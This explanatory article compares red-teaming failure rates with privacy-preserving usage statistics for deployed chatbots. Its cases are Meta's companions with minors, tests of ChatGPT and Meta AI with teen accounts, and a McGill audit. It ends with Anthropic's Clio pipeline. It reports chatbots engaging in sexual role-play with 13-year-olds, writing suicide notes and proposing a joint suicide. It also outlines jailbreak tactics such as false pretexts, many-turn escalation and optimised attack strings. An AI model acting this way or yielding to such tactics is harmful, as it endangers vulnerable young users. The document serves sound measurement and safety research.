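# Combining adversarial testing with privacy-preserving usage analysis to measure what deployed chatbots do

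## Why a test result and a usage statistic can disagree about the same chatbot

There are two main ways to measure how a chatbot behaves once the public is using it. In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, people or programs try to make the chatbot produce output that its rules forbid. Usage analysis counts how often something happens in records of real conversations between users and the chatbot. Because those conversations are private, a company can have software do the counting and show its staff only totals, which is called privacy-preserving usage analysis. Both methods usually produce a percentage, and the two percentages for the same chatbot can differ by a factor of thousands even if neither measurement contains a mistake.

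### Meta's chatbots in April 2025

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (April 2025) described several months of testing Meta's AI companions on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. The newspaper held hundreds of conversations, some with Meta AI, the company's own assistant, and some with characters that users had built on the same technology. When the testing began in January, Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the test user opened by stating an age and a school grade. The chatbots often refused or steered toward something innocent, but testers regularly got past the refusal by asking the character to return to the earlier scene.

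*Meta changes AI chatbots after report* (Nusca, 2025) notes that Meta did not deny the behaviour. The company instead attacked the method, with a spokesman calling the use that the Journal described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users* (Gülen, 2025) reports that, by Meta's count, sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses that users under 18 received over a 30-day period through Meta AI and AI Studio, the company's tool for building characters.

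Both accounts can be true. The Journal picked conversations that might go wrong, while Meta measured sexual content as a share of all responses to minors, including those about homework and sports. Suppose 4 of every 10,000 responses to minors are replies to a user pressing for sexual role-play, and the chatbot complies half the time. Sexual content then makes up 0.02% of responses to minors, but a tester who presses in the same way gets it half the time. If minors started using the chatbot much more for homework, the 0.02% would fall and the tester's result would stay the same.

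Meta was right that the tests were unrepresentative. A random sample of 300 minors' conversations with the product, each with 20 responses, would contain 6,000 responses, of which about one would be sexual at Meta's rate of 0.02%. The Journal got sexual responses routinely. But it had likened its tactics to red teaming, which looks for weaknesses that common use may not expose, and had not presented its chats as a sample of ordinary use. Meta's word "hypothetical" is harder to defend, because its own 0.02% is a share of responses that real accounts received. The spokesman's description of people who "spend hours manipulating" the product also fits badly with a Meta employee's internal note, quoted by the Journal, which said the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" even after a user gave an age of 13.

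### Which question each number can settle

A policy violation is a response that breaks the written rules the developer or tester applies, so the same transcript can be a violation under one set of rules and pass under another. Meta's internal standards, reported by Reuters and excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports*, allowed a chatbot to describe a child's attractiveness but forbade it to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. A count of violations under those standards would have left out responses that most parents would consider unacceptable. Meta said that it was revising the document and that its chatbots should never have held such conversations.

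The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce a policy violation. It depends on choices such as who wrote the attempts and how often they tried. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes much red teaming as a kind of "existence proof", which finds examples of bad behaviour without trying to count them, so it yields no rate. The Journal, for example, published transcripts and said that barriers "regularly" gave way, but it did not report how many of its hundreds of conversations ended in sexual content.

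Prevalence is the share of real responses, conversations or users in which a behaviour occurs. A prevalence figure is close to meaningless without its unit, as the arithmetic below shows. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so a model or a rule, called a grader, usually labels each response as violating or not, and it makes mistakes. Meta writes in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it has started to use AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content on its platforms.

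These terms correspond to four different questions, and in April 2025 the public had good evidence on only some of them.

| Question | What settles it | What the public knew about Meta's chatbots and minors |
|---|---|---|
| Can it happen? | One authentic transcript | Yes; the Journal had transcripts |
| How easily? | An attack success rate | No rate; repeated asking regularly worked |
| How often? | Prevalence per response or per conversation | 0.02% of responses over 30 days, by Meta's own estimate |
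| To how many people? | Prevalence per user | Nothing |

Which row matters depends on who is asking. A month after the Journal's story, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and the offices of 27 other states sent Meta six questions about what the company had allowed, what the chatbots could still do and for whom, and whether Meta would stop it. None asked how often it happened. That makes sense for a prosecutor, since a product that will engage in sexual role-play with a 13-year-old is a problem at any frequency. The lower rows are necessary for a company deciding which of twenty problems to fix first, or a researcher who wants to know how many children a problem affects.

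### What 0.02% means for one teenager

As a fraction, 0.02% is 1 response in 5,000. That sounds negligible, and for a single response it nearly is. But nobody uses a chatbot for a single response. If each response carries the same small probability *p* of being sexual, independently of all the others, then a person who receives *n* responses sees at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

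With *p* = 0.0002, the chance is 1% at *n* = 50 responses, 9.5% at 500, and 63% at 5,000. Five hundred responses in 30 days is about 17 a day, which is a lot for someone who uses the chatbot as a search box but not for someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening.

The same formula describes a persistent tester. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a harmful prompt that has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try. Someone who sends it 392 times has a 98% chance of at least one success, whether that person is a red-teamer or a teenage user.

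The 9.5% figure assumes that sexual responses are spread evenly across users and occur independently, and neither assumption is likely to hold. Sexual role-play runs over many turns, so one sexual response makes the next far more probable, and a user who finds that a character will go along with it may well come back. At the opposite extreme, a handful of accounts would receive nearly all the sexual responses. The table below uses an invented population of one million teenagers who each receive 500 responses in a month. Of those 500 million responses, 0.02%, or 100,000, are sexual. The rows differ only in how those 100,000 responses are distributed among the teenagers.

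| How the 100,000 sexual responses fall | Teenagers who see at least one | Share of teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| One each, never two to the same person | 100,000 | 10% |
| Evenly and independently | about 95,000 | 9.5% |
| 10 to each affected teenager | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 to each affected teenager | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Every response that the affected teenagers receive | 200 | 0.02% |

If everyone receives *n* responses and a share *p* of all responses is sexual, the share of users who see any lies somewhere between *p* and *n* times *p*. Here the upper bound is 500 times the lower, and the per-response figure alone can't show where in that range the true share falls. It also isn't obvious which end of the range is better. In the top row, a tenth of all teenagers see a single sexual response, perhaps a clumsy one that they ignore. In the fourth row, 999 in 1,000 see no sexual responses, and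 the remaining one has a month of sustained sexual role-play. A safety team would respond to the first case with a better filter and to the second with something closer to account-level intervention.

Counting by conversation gives another figure. If each conversation in this population has 20 responses, there are 25 million conversations. If each sexual conversation contains 10 sexual responses, 10,000 conversations are affected, or 0.04%. A spokesman or a critic could therefore correctly report the same month's sexual content as "0.02% of responses", "0.04% of conversations" or, if no teenager had more than one such conversation, "1% of teenagers".

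Meta has long made a choice of this kind for posts. Its enforcement reports, as Meta's *Sharing results* explains, define prevalence as an estimate of the percentage of times that people see violating content. The unit is a view, and since a chatbot's response usually has one reader, a share of responses is the natural equivalent. Counting by person can give a very different impression. According to Devdiscourse's *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude*, a court filing disclosed that 19% of young teenage Instagram users in a Meta survey had seen unwanted nude or sexual images. A Meta spokesman objected that the figure came from asking users about their experiences and not from a review of posts. That is a fair description of the difference, though for a parent the survey's unit is arguably the right one. (The survey concerned images on Instagram and had nothing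 to do with chatbots.)

### What Meta left out

The 0.02% figure is hard to use because Meta did not publish its definition of sexual content. A broad definition would include factual answers about contraception, which break no sensible rule, so the figure would overstate the problem. A narrow one, limited to explicit descriptions of sex acts, would exclude the romantic build-up that the Journal's testers met first, so the figure would understate it.

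The company also did not publish its grader's error rate, which matters more than usual when the content being counted is so rare. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 5,000 harmless responses would report 0.02% even if none of the responses were sexual. Katsha (2025), in *Meta's AI Chatbots Can Have Sexually Explicit Conversations With Underage Users*, writes that the company "approximated" the share, which suggests an estimate from a sample or a classifier rather than a full count. The company gave the figure in a statement to the press and did not include its method.

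The third omission is the number of users affected, which would have shown where the real product falls in the table above. Meta has this information and outsiders do not, because Meta can link responses to accounts.

It is also unclear who counted as under 18. If Meta went by the age on the account, the figure left out any 15-year-old who had signed up as an adult. After hearing of the Journal's findings, Meta cut off sexual role-play with Meta AI for accounts registered to minors. The newspaper's last tests before publication still found Meta AI often willing when a user merely said in the conversation that they were underage, and a count by registered age would miss those conversations. The press accounts give no dates for the 30 days, so they may have fallen before or after Meta's change.

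### The test figures from New Mexico

Ten months later, another set of percentages appeared that looked far worse. In February 2026, Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, testified as an expert witness in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over the safety of children on its platforms. The evidence included an internal Meta report from June 2025 on tests of a chatbot product. The product failed 66.8%, 63.6% and 54.8% of the time in three categories of test, according to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). Meta responded that these results were the reason it never launched the product.

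If that is so, the report is an example of testing that worked. However, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026) reports that McCoy told the court Meta had released chatbot features without proper testing. The two claims can both be true, since a company can hold back one product after a bad test and release others with too little testing.

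The 66.8% figure is the share of tests in the worst category in which Meta's chatbots violated content policies. It is not a share of conversations, so comparing it with 0.02% does not show that Meta understated the problem more than three-thousandfold. *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, a summary by McCoy's own university, NYU Tandon, says the chatbots violate content policies "up to 67% of the time", which a casual reader will take to mean two out of three conversations.

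Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing even two attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must be a valid measurement of its own quantity. By analogy, nobody would call a new drug better because its two-year survival rate beats the old drug's three-year rate, however many patients took part. The Meta figures fail the first condition in several ways. Each test figure is a share of tests on a product that Meta says it never released, while the usage figure is a share of all responses to minors from products in daily use. The tests covered three categories under Meta's content policies, while the usage figure covered "sexual content", which was not defined. Even the three test figures can't be used to rank the product's weaknesses unless the prompts in each category were equally hard to resist.

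The dates also differ, and each percentage applies to only one version of one product. Meta's usage figure dates from April 2025 at the latest, and the test report from June. By the end of August, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025), Meta had announced that its chatbots would no longer engage teenagers in any romantic or sexualised conversation.

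The trial's outcome does not help to choose between them. TechCentral's *Jury finds Meta enabled child exploitation* reports that the jury found that Meta violated the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million, but the case concerned Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp as a whole, and Meta said it would appeal.

A high failure rate in tests is compatible with a prevalence as low as Meta's. If the company had launched the product and 3 in every 10,000 responses had answered prompts like those in the worst test category, a failure rate of 66.8% would have made violations 0.02% of responses. If 1 response in 100 had answered such a prompt, the share would have been 0.67%. The failure rate comes from the test report, but only usage data can show how often real users send such prompts.

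## How adversarial testing produces a failure rate

An attack success rate, such as the 66.8% in Meta's internal report, is the fraction of attempts in which the chatbot fails. The testers decide which attempts to make, how often to repeat each one, and which responses count as failures, so two competent teams can test the same chatbot in the same week and get very different percentages.

### From a rule to a percentage

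A test first needs a rule for deciding which responses are failures. A company usually starts from its own policies. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) notes that some worrying responses break no existing policy, and staff must then decide whether to write a new one. Outside groups set their own rules. *Fake Friend* (2025), a test of ChatGPT by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate, counts an answer as harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. Under that rule, a dangerous diet plan is a failure even if it comes with a health warning.

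The tester then chooses which version of the chatbot to test. The most direct access to the model is through the API, the programming interface that other software uses to send it prompts, though some developers keep a few filters on there too. The public app can add hidden instructions, filters on prompts and answers, age checks and a memory of earlier chats to the same model. An account that lists a child's age may have even stricter limits. Results from one of these versions don't carry over to the others. OpenAI says that testing an early model without safeguards is a good way to look for new risks, but that it won't find gaps in the safeguards the company plans to add.

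Testers next try to make the chatbot fail. In the beginners' guide in Indicator, a publication that runs its own tests of AI tools, testers define the harms, invent personas and build a library of prompts before they start exploring. Prompts can also come from real conversations. Some prompts ask directly for something forbidden, while others present the request as innocent, for example as part of a story or a school project. Some attacks disguise the request in an encoding, or add a string of characters that a program has optimised to defeat refusals. Testers with API access can also change settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

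An attempt can be one prompt and one response, or a long conversation that starts harmlessly and works toward the real request. The two can produce very different failure rates. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) cites research in which many-turn attacks succeeded 96% of the time against a model that almost never failed when attacked with a single prompt.

The last step is to grade the responses. The simplest grader is a keyword rule, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. A second language model can apply a more detailed rubric. Human grading is slower but practical for 1,200 responses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had researchers label each one by hand, a second researcher check the labels, and a third help settle disagreements.

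To interpret the resulting percentage, a reader needs to know all of these choices, the date and the model version. Publishing the prompts also lets others repeat the test. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, for example, printed all 60 of its prompts. But OpenAI warns that publishing a working attack can help people misuse the model, so testers have to weigh letting others check their work against the harm that publication could do.

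### People, programs and test accounts

Expert testers are best at finding kinds of failure that nobody had listed. OpenAI recruits people with knowledge of fields such as natural science, cybersecurity and regional politics, partly because a layperson may not be able to tell whether a technical answer is dangerous. The company expects that judging answers will take more expertise as models improve. But experts are slow, and a few dozen of them can't make enough attempts to produce a stable failure rate.

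In automated testing, one model writes the attacks and another usually grades the results. Attacking models tend either to repeat strategies that already work or to produce new ones that don't. OpenAI addresses this by training the attacking model with one reward for success and another for differing from its own earlier attacks. This training finds more failures, but the success rate then depends as much on the attacker's skill as on the chatbot's weakness. The chatbot may also detect that an artificial conversation is a test.

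Outside groups mostly use test accounts, which show them the same product the public sees and don't require the company's permission, although the company may close them. The groups often cannot tell which model version answered, or whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. AI companies also use test accounts on each other's chatbots, including Meta, which had dismissed the Wall Street Journal's test accounts as "manufactured" in April 2025. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* summarises a WIRED report that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project posed as under-18s on rival chatbots, and sent more than 45,000 prompts in a single round in August 2025.

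### ChatGPT and three invented 13-year-olds

For *Fake Friend*, researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three fictional 13-year-olds: one depressed, one fixated on losing weight and one curious about alcohol and drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each and worked through them in recorded conversations of up to two hours, adding questions as they went. When ChatGPT refused, they could usually get an answer by saying the request was for a presentation or a friend. One account received advice on self-harm within two minutes and a set of suicide notes after 72 minutes.

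The 53% figure that made the headlines comes from a separate exercise. The researchers sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times, without a teenager's account, and labelled 638 of the 1,200 responses harmful. Education Week (2025) mistakenly attributed the 1,200 responses to the case studies of fake teenagers, presenting a result about the API as one about children's accounts.

The app did worse on the only measure that covers both tests, the number of prompts that led to a harmful response. In the app conversations, 45 of the 60 prompts did so, compared with only 36 at the API, where each prompt was tried 20 times. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suggests that hidden instructions in the app may make the model more compliant. A simpler explanation is that the app testers were holding a conversation, so they could reword a request or persist with it, and earlier messages provided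 context. Each API prompt was sent without any earlier messages.

*Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the study's exchanges with ChatGPT. ChatGPT typically warned the user and then gave a detailed plan anyway. OpenAI did not directly address the findings. It said that it was still working on how ChatGPT can "identify and respond appropriately in sensitive situations", and that some conversations begin innocently before moving into sensitive territory.

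### Meta AI and nine teenage accounts

Later the same month Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, advised that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI. According to The Washington Post's *Instagram’s chatbot helped teen accounts plan suicide* (2025), adult testers had spent two months assessing the chatbot with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm lab, using nine accounts with teenagers' ages. In one conversation the chatbot proposed a joint suicide, and brought the plan up again in later chats.

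The best-known number from this work is that Meta AI responded with an appropriate crisis intervention about 1 time in 5. That rate covers conversations whose prompts clearly contained self-harm or suicide content, according to *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025). The published assessment, Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, quotes many exchanges but does not give the total number of conversations. If there were 20, chance alone would leave the true rate between about 8% and 42%; with 200, the range would be about 15% to 26%. The rate also does not separate failures by severity, since a reply that merely lacked a hotline number would count the same as one that encouraged suicide.

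The Post's reporter also tried the chatbot and got a milder result on suicide than Common Sense Media did. When he mentioned suicide bluntly, Meta AI often ended the conversation and sometimes gave a hotline number. He noted that his chats were shorter and less realistic than Common Sense Media's. Meta AI did not block his tests on eating disorders, and it drafted him a 700-calorie daily meal plan.

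Meta answered that content encouraging suicide or eating disorders "is not permitted, period", and that it was working on the problems. Torney complained to a Senate subcommittee that when his organisation sent Meta the findings two business days before publication, only the company's crisis communications team got in touch.

### 420 automated attacks

Steel and colleagues at McGill University designed their 2026 audit to separate the app from the API. They chose ten harmful outputs in six categories from a Canadian online safety bill and had one attacking model try to elicit each output in English and in French, usually three times, for a total of 60 conversations per system and 420 across seven systems. The attacker opened with a harmless topic and escalated. A grading model from a company outside the audit checked each reply for a refusal and rated how convincing and how specific it was,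 each from 1 to 5. A conversation counted as a successful attack if any reply scored at least 4 on both.

The attacker succeeded in 145 of the audit's 420 conversations, or 35%, but the rate varied widely between chatbots. Through the API, it was 62% for both Google's Gemini and ChatGPT, and 2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku. In the consumer apps, it was 67% for Gemini, 38% for ChatGPT and 5% for Meta AI, where a filter blocked many requests before the model could answer.

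ChatGPT's failure rate was lower in the app than through the API. The app's safeguards could explain the difference, but so could the model, because the app mostly served a smaller one than Steel and colleagues had tested through the API. They therefore don't conclude that the safeguards work. They also say that their attacker imitates a determined user who knows something about getting past refusals. Someone who asked naively would presumably see fewer failures.

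### Why more attempts give a higher rate

The formula that gave a teenager's chance of seeing at least one sexual response also applies to a tester's attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 2%, that chance is 64% for 50 attempts and 98% for 200. A company that makes one attempt and a critic who makes 200 could therefore report 2% and 98% for the same request and the same chatbot. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that attacks that often fail on the first try can approach 100% success with repeated attempts, and that measuring this directly takes a large number of samples.

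The formula describes one request that a tester repeats. A test normally covers many requests, and a chatbot resists some far better than others. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore lets *p* vary between requests. The share of requests that succeed within *k* attempts is then 1 − E[(1 − *p*)^*k*], where E is the average over requests. This share is never higher than the simple formula gives for the average *p*, and it can be much lower. In the invented example below, the average success rate for a single attempt is 2% in every row.

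| How the chatbot treats the requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 64% | nearly 100% |
| One in 5 succeeds 10% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| One in 50 always succeeds, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

*Fake Friend* is a real case close to the bottom row. Of its 60 prompts, 24 produced no harmful responses in 20 tries each. The other 36 produced all 638 harmful responses, failing 89% of the time. If every prompt had a 53% chance of a harmful response on each try, the chance of a given prompt getting through 20 tries without one would be about 1 in 4 million. Whether ChatGPT gave a harmful response therefore depended mostly on the prompt, and repeating the prompt changed little.

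Because the responses to each prompt were so alike, the 1,200 responses carry much less information than 1,200 independent ones would. The margin of error around 53% is more like 11 to 13 percentage points than the roughly 3 points that independent responses would give. Even that wider margin assumes that the 60 prompts were a random sample from some larger set. Researchers drew them up to reflect known interests of vulnerable teenagers, and a different list could have changed the result a lot.

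Other experiments fall between the extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds that each request follows the independent-attempts formula, so its shortfall from a 100% success rate shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many requests, the shortfall often shrinks only as a power of the number of attempts, which is much slower. This happens because, once the easy requests have succeeded, further progress depends on requests with a tiny chance of success on each attempt. One model tested, Llama 3 8B, had too few such requests to show the pattern.

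*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, to describe how the chance of success varies from one harmful request to another. It also distinguishes repeating one request, where every try faces the same request's difficulty, from drawing a new request and a new prompt each time. In the second case, every try has the average probability of success, so the simple formula applies. In the bottom row of the table, someone who asks for 50 different forbidden things, chosen at random, has a 64% chance of getting at least one, even though repeating any single request doesn't help.

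Repeating a request also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment in which the tester sent 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any special attack. A keyword rule put the success rate at 100%, because every request had at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. The author's own reading of the responses put it at about 42%, which the paper calls an informal observation. This gap is unsurprising, because a grader that wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses will flag at least one of 100 more than 99% of the time. A best-of-100 score from a mediocre grader is therefore nearly useless.

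### When two rates can be compared

A published attack success rate is often the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked, rather than the share of attempts that worked. Chouldechova and colleagues show how much this can distort a comparison. They examine a study that reported 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an established one, on the same version of Meta's Llama 2. The study generated 392 responses per request for its own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but generated only one response per request for the established method.

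Another study compared 17 attack methods, with about 50 attempts per request, and the best had an 88% success rate on a small Llama 2 model. As a control, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests to that model 50 times each at a high temperature, with no attack, and got 83%. The two figures come from different graders, so the 5-point gap means little, but the comparison suggests that much of the best attack's apparent success came from repeated attempts.

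A test can overstate the failure rate if some of its requests are acceptable to answer. The study of 17 methods used 160 prompts that were supposed to ask for things AI companies forbid, and some models answered half of them on the first try. One prompt asked how to use adult dating apps successfully, which no sensible reading of the companies' policies forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only 1 of the 10 prompts in the political activities category. A milder form of this objection applies to *Fake Friend*, because its list includes a few questions with ordinary factual answers, such as one about wound healing.

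Even with identical requests and the same number of attempts, a grader can make two equally safe chatbots look different. A grader's sensitivity is the share of true violations that it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it correctly passes. If the true attack success rate is *α*, the rate that the tester should expect to observe is

sensitivity × *α* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *α*).

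Suppose that two chatbots each fail half the time, and that the grader judges 80% of each chatbot's responses correctly. If it flags 90% of the first chatbot's failures and 30% of its safe responses, the measured failure rate is 60%. If it flags 76% of the second chatbot's failures and 16% of its safe responses, the measured rate is 46%. This can happen in practice because chatbots refuse in different styles. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose graders often mistook Claude 2.1's safe responses for harmful ones but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each chatbot and each attack method, which few studies do.

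The McGill audit's comparison between Gemini's 62% and Claude Haiku's 2% is fairly reliable despite this critique, because all the systems faced the same attacking model, targets and grader. A grader would have to be wildly inconsistent to produce a gap that wide from equal true rates. However, the attacker used only one strategy, and a different one might find Claude's weak points. The gap between Claude Haiku's 2% and Meta AI's 5% could easily be chance, since it amounts to 1 success versus 3 in 60 conversations each.

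Comparisons between studies are much weaker. Meta AI gave an appropriate response in only about a fifth of Common Sense Media's crisis conversations in 2025, and ten months later it resisted 95% of McGill's attacks. The product may well have improved in between, but an unchanged product could also have produced both figures, because the studies defined failure differently. Common Sense Media counted a missing crisis intervention as a failure, while the McGill grader counted only full and specific compliance with a harmful request. The accounts and most of the harms also differed.

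### What a single failure proves

These problems affect only claims about rates. If a company says that its product cannot do something, one authentic transcript of the product doing it is enough to refute the claim. Torney told the Senate subcommittee that Meta had repeatedly claimed to have fixed the problems Common Sense Media found, but that the organisation's researchers still obtained harmful responses on September 12, 2025, four days before the hearing. Those responses are enough to refute a claim that the problems were gone, but they can't show whether the failures had become rarer. To measure that, Common Sense Media would have had to repeat the original test and count the failures.

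The transcript has to be checkable, so screen recordings and dates matter. Because a chatbot's output is partly random and companies update their models often, a failure is reproducible if it recurs at a reasonable rate on the same version, even if it doesn't occur on every try.

A test that finds no failures supports a much weaker conclusion. Claude Haiku resisted all 30 of the McGill audit's English attacks, but a system that fails on 10% of such attacks would still resist all 30 about 4% of the time.

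A severe failure also deserves attention even when its frequency is unknown. O'Brien and Ortutay cite a July 2025 estimate that about 800 million people were using ChatGPT. At that scale, a failure that reaches one user in a million would reach 800 people, which is tolerable for a wrong recipe but not for a suicide plan. Severity also depends on how much the answer adds to what the user could have found elsewhere. Much of the information in the *Fake Friend* transcripts is available through an ordinary web search. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, argues that the chatbot is still worse because it assembles the information into a plan for one particular person and can write a suicide note for a child to leave her parents, which a search engine can't do.

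## How usage is analysed without people reading the conversations

Chatbot records can be used to measure how often users ask for something dangerous, but they also contain what users say about their health, money and employers. A company can have a language model read the records and give staff only descriptions and totals for large groups of conversations. In 2024 Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of such a system, Clio, which analyses conversations with its chatbot Claude.

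### One conversation on its way through Clio

Marta, an invented user, works in a bakery with 12 employees. She names the bakery and its village, and asks Claude to help her write to the owner about six weeks of unpaid overtime. Near the end of the conversation, she mentions that she has barely slept for a month and asks whether that is normal.

In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe the next step. A small, cheap model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads the conversation and answers questions about it, which Anthropic calls facets. One facet is the user's overall request, which the model must state in at most two sentences, without names or other proper nouns. For Marta, it might write, "The user asked for help writing to an employer about unpaid overtime." This summary leaves out the insomnia as well as the bakery and the village. Other facets can record the language, the number of turns,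 or a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is.

Another model turns the request into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. Clio then groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard algorithm that looks for *k* central points. If the embeddings are *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, it tries to choose centres *c*₁ to *c*ₖ that minimise

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖*e*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ‖²,

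the total squared distance from each embedding to its nearest centre. It starts with provisional centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats until little changes. Marta's request lands among other people's disputes about pay. Anthropic does not publish its values of *k*, because they would help people who coordinate abuse to stay too small to form a cluster of their own.

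Clio next discards every cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts. For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads 50 summaries from inside it and 50 similar ones from outside, then writes a title and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from the outside summaries. Marta's cluster might become "Draft messages to employers about unpaid wages". Clio then scores the description for privacy from 1 to 5, where 3 means it might narrow the subject down to a few thousand people. A title such as "Draft complaints from staff at a small village bakery" should score 2, and Clio would remove the cluster.

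Finally, the model sorts the clusters into broader groups, and those into still broader ones. An analyst might open "Write professional correspondence", then "Handle disputes at work", and find Marta's cluster there, with its size and a breakdown by language, without ever seeing what she wrote.

### How well Clio recovers topics and hides people

To test the whole pipeline, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics, such as financial planning. Clio grouped the conversations into small clusters and then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and did almost equally well in every language. On a similar set of 19,488 conversations about 18 unethical or dangerous topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to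 the test data, because Claude did not readily write such conversations and some of the topics overlapped.

The test was easier than real use, since Clio had the list of topics and Claude had written the conversations that Claude then sorted. Real conversations also wander. Anthropic staff compared 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful, with the summaries that Claude had written, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main failure was the one that befell Marta's insomnia: in a long conversation on several subjects, the summary sometimes left one out. (A small number of employees can read conversations for purposes such as this, so "without people reading" describes Clio's normal operation and not its validation.)

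The 94% accuracy figure also applies only to topics. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic warns that the 2024 paper did not validate facets that require judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state. The figure therefore doesn't support a claim that, say, 5% of users were distressed.

In the privacy test, a model scored the text at three stages of an analysis of 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and no cluster description scored below 4. The model had correctly graded 98% of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained private details that staff and models had planted.

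That is encouraging, but the sample of clusters was probably small. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as they do in the paper's cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would make about 50 clusters. With no failures in 50 clusters, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%. The paper's list of experiments instead gives the size of the privacy test as 25,000 conversations, which would lower that limit to about 1.2%.

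The paper estimates that analysing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for the first step, in which a model reads every conversation. At that rate, analysing ten million would cost less than $5,000, so a company that can afford to run a chatbot can also afford to analyse its use.

### What Anthropic has used it for

The first published analysis covered one million conversations from October 2024. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of them. A later study, cited in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), applied Clio to more than four million conversations to find out which economic tasks people use Claude for.

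In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic tells users that for research Clio extracts only general patterns and omits private details. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and can trace the results back to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff may see these results, and they can also read flagged conversations. In one case, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic banned. The company has also used Clio to find mistakes in its safety graders.

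In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote their own questions, which Anthropic ran on about 250,000 conversations per group. The Stanford group found, for example, that in over half of the conversations people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo.

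The outsiders received only aggregated results, so they couldn't read the underlying conversations to check whether Claude had understood a question. They tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters.

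Questions that presuppose an answer are especially risky. If the model is asked what Claude did wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in every one. In Anthropic's example, a model asked about users' attitudes to running might record that someone dislikes running just because they asked for book recommendations. Anthropic advises researchers to let the model answer that there is nothing to report.

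### Finding a behaviour and counting it

Clustering is good at finding things nobody thought to look for. A team that only counts harms on a prepared list will miss any others, and the spam network above would not have been on most lists. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio after Claude first gained the ability to operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections, because both times they expected problems they could not name in advance.

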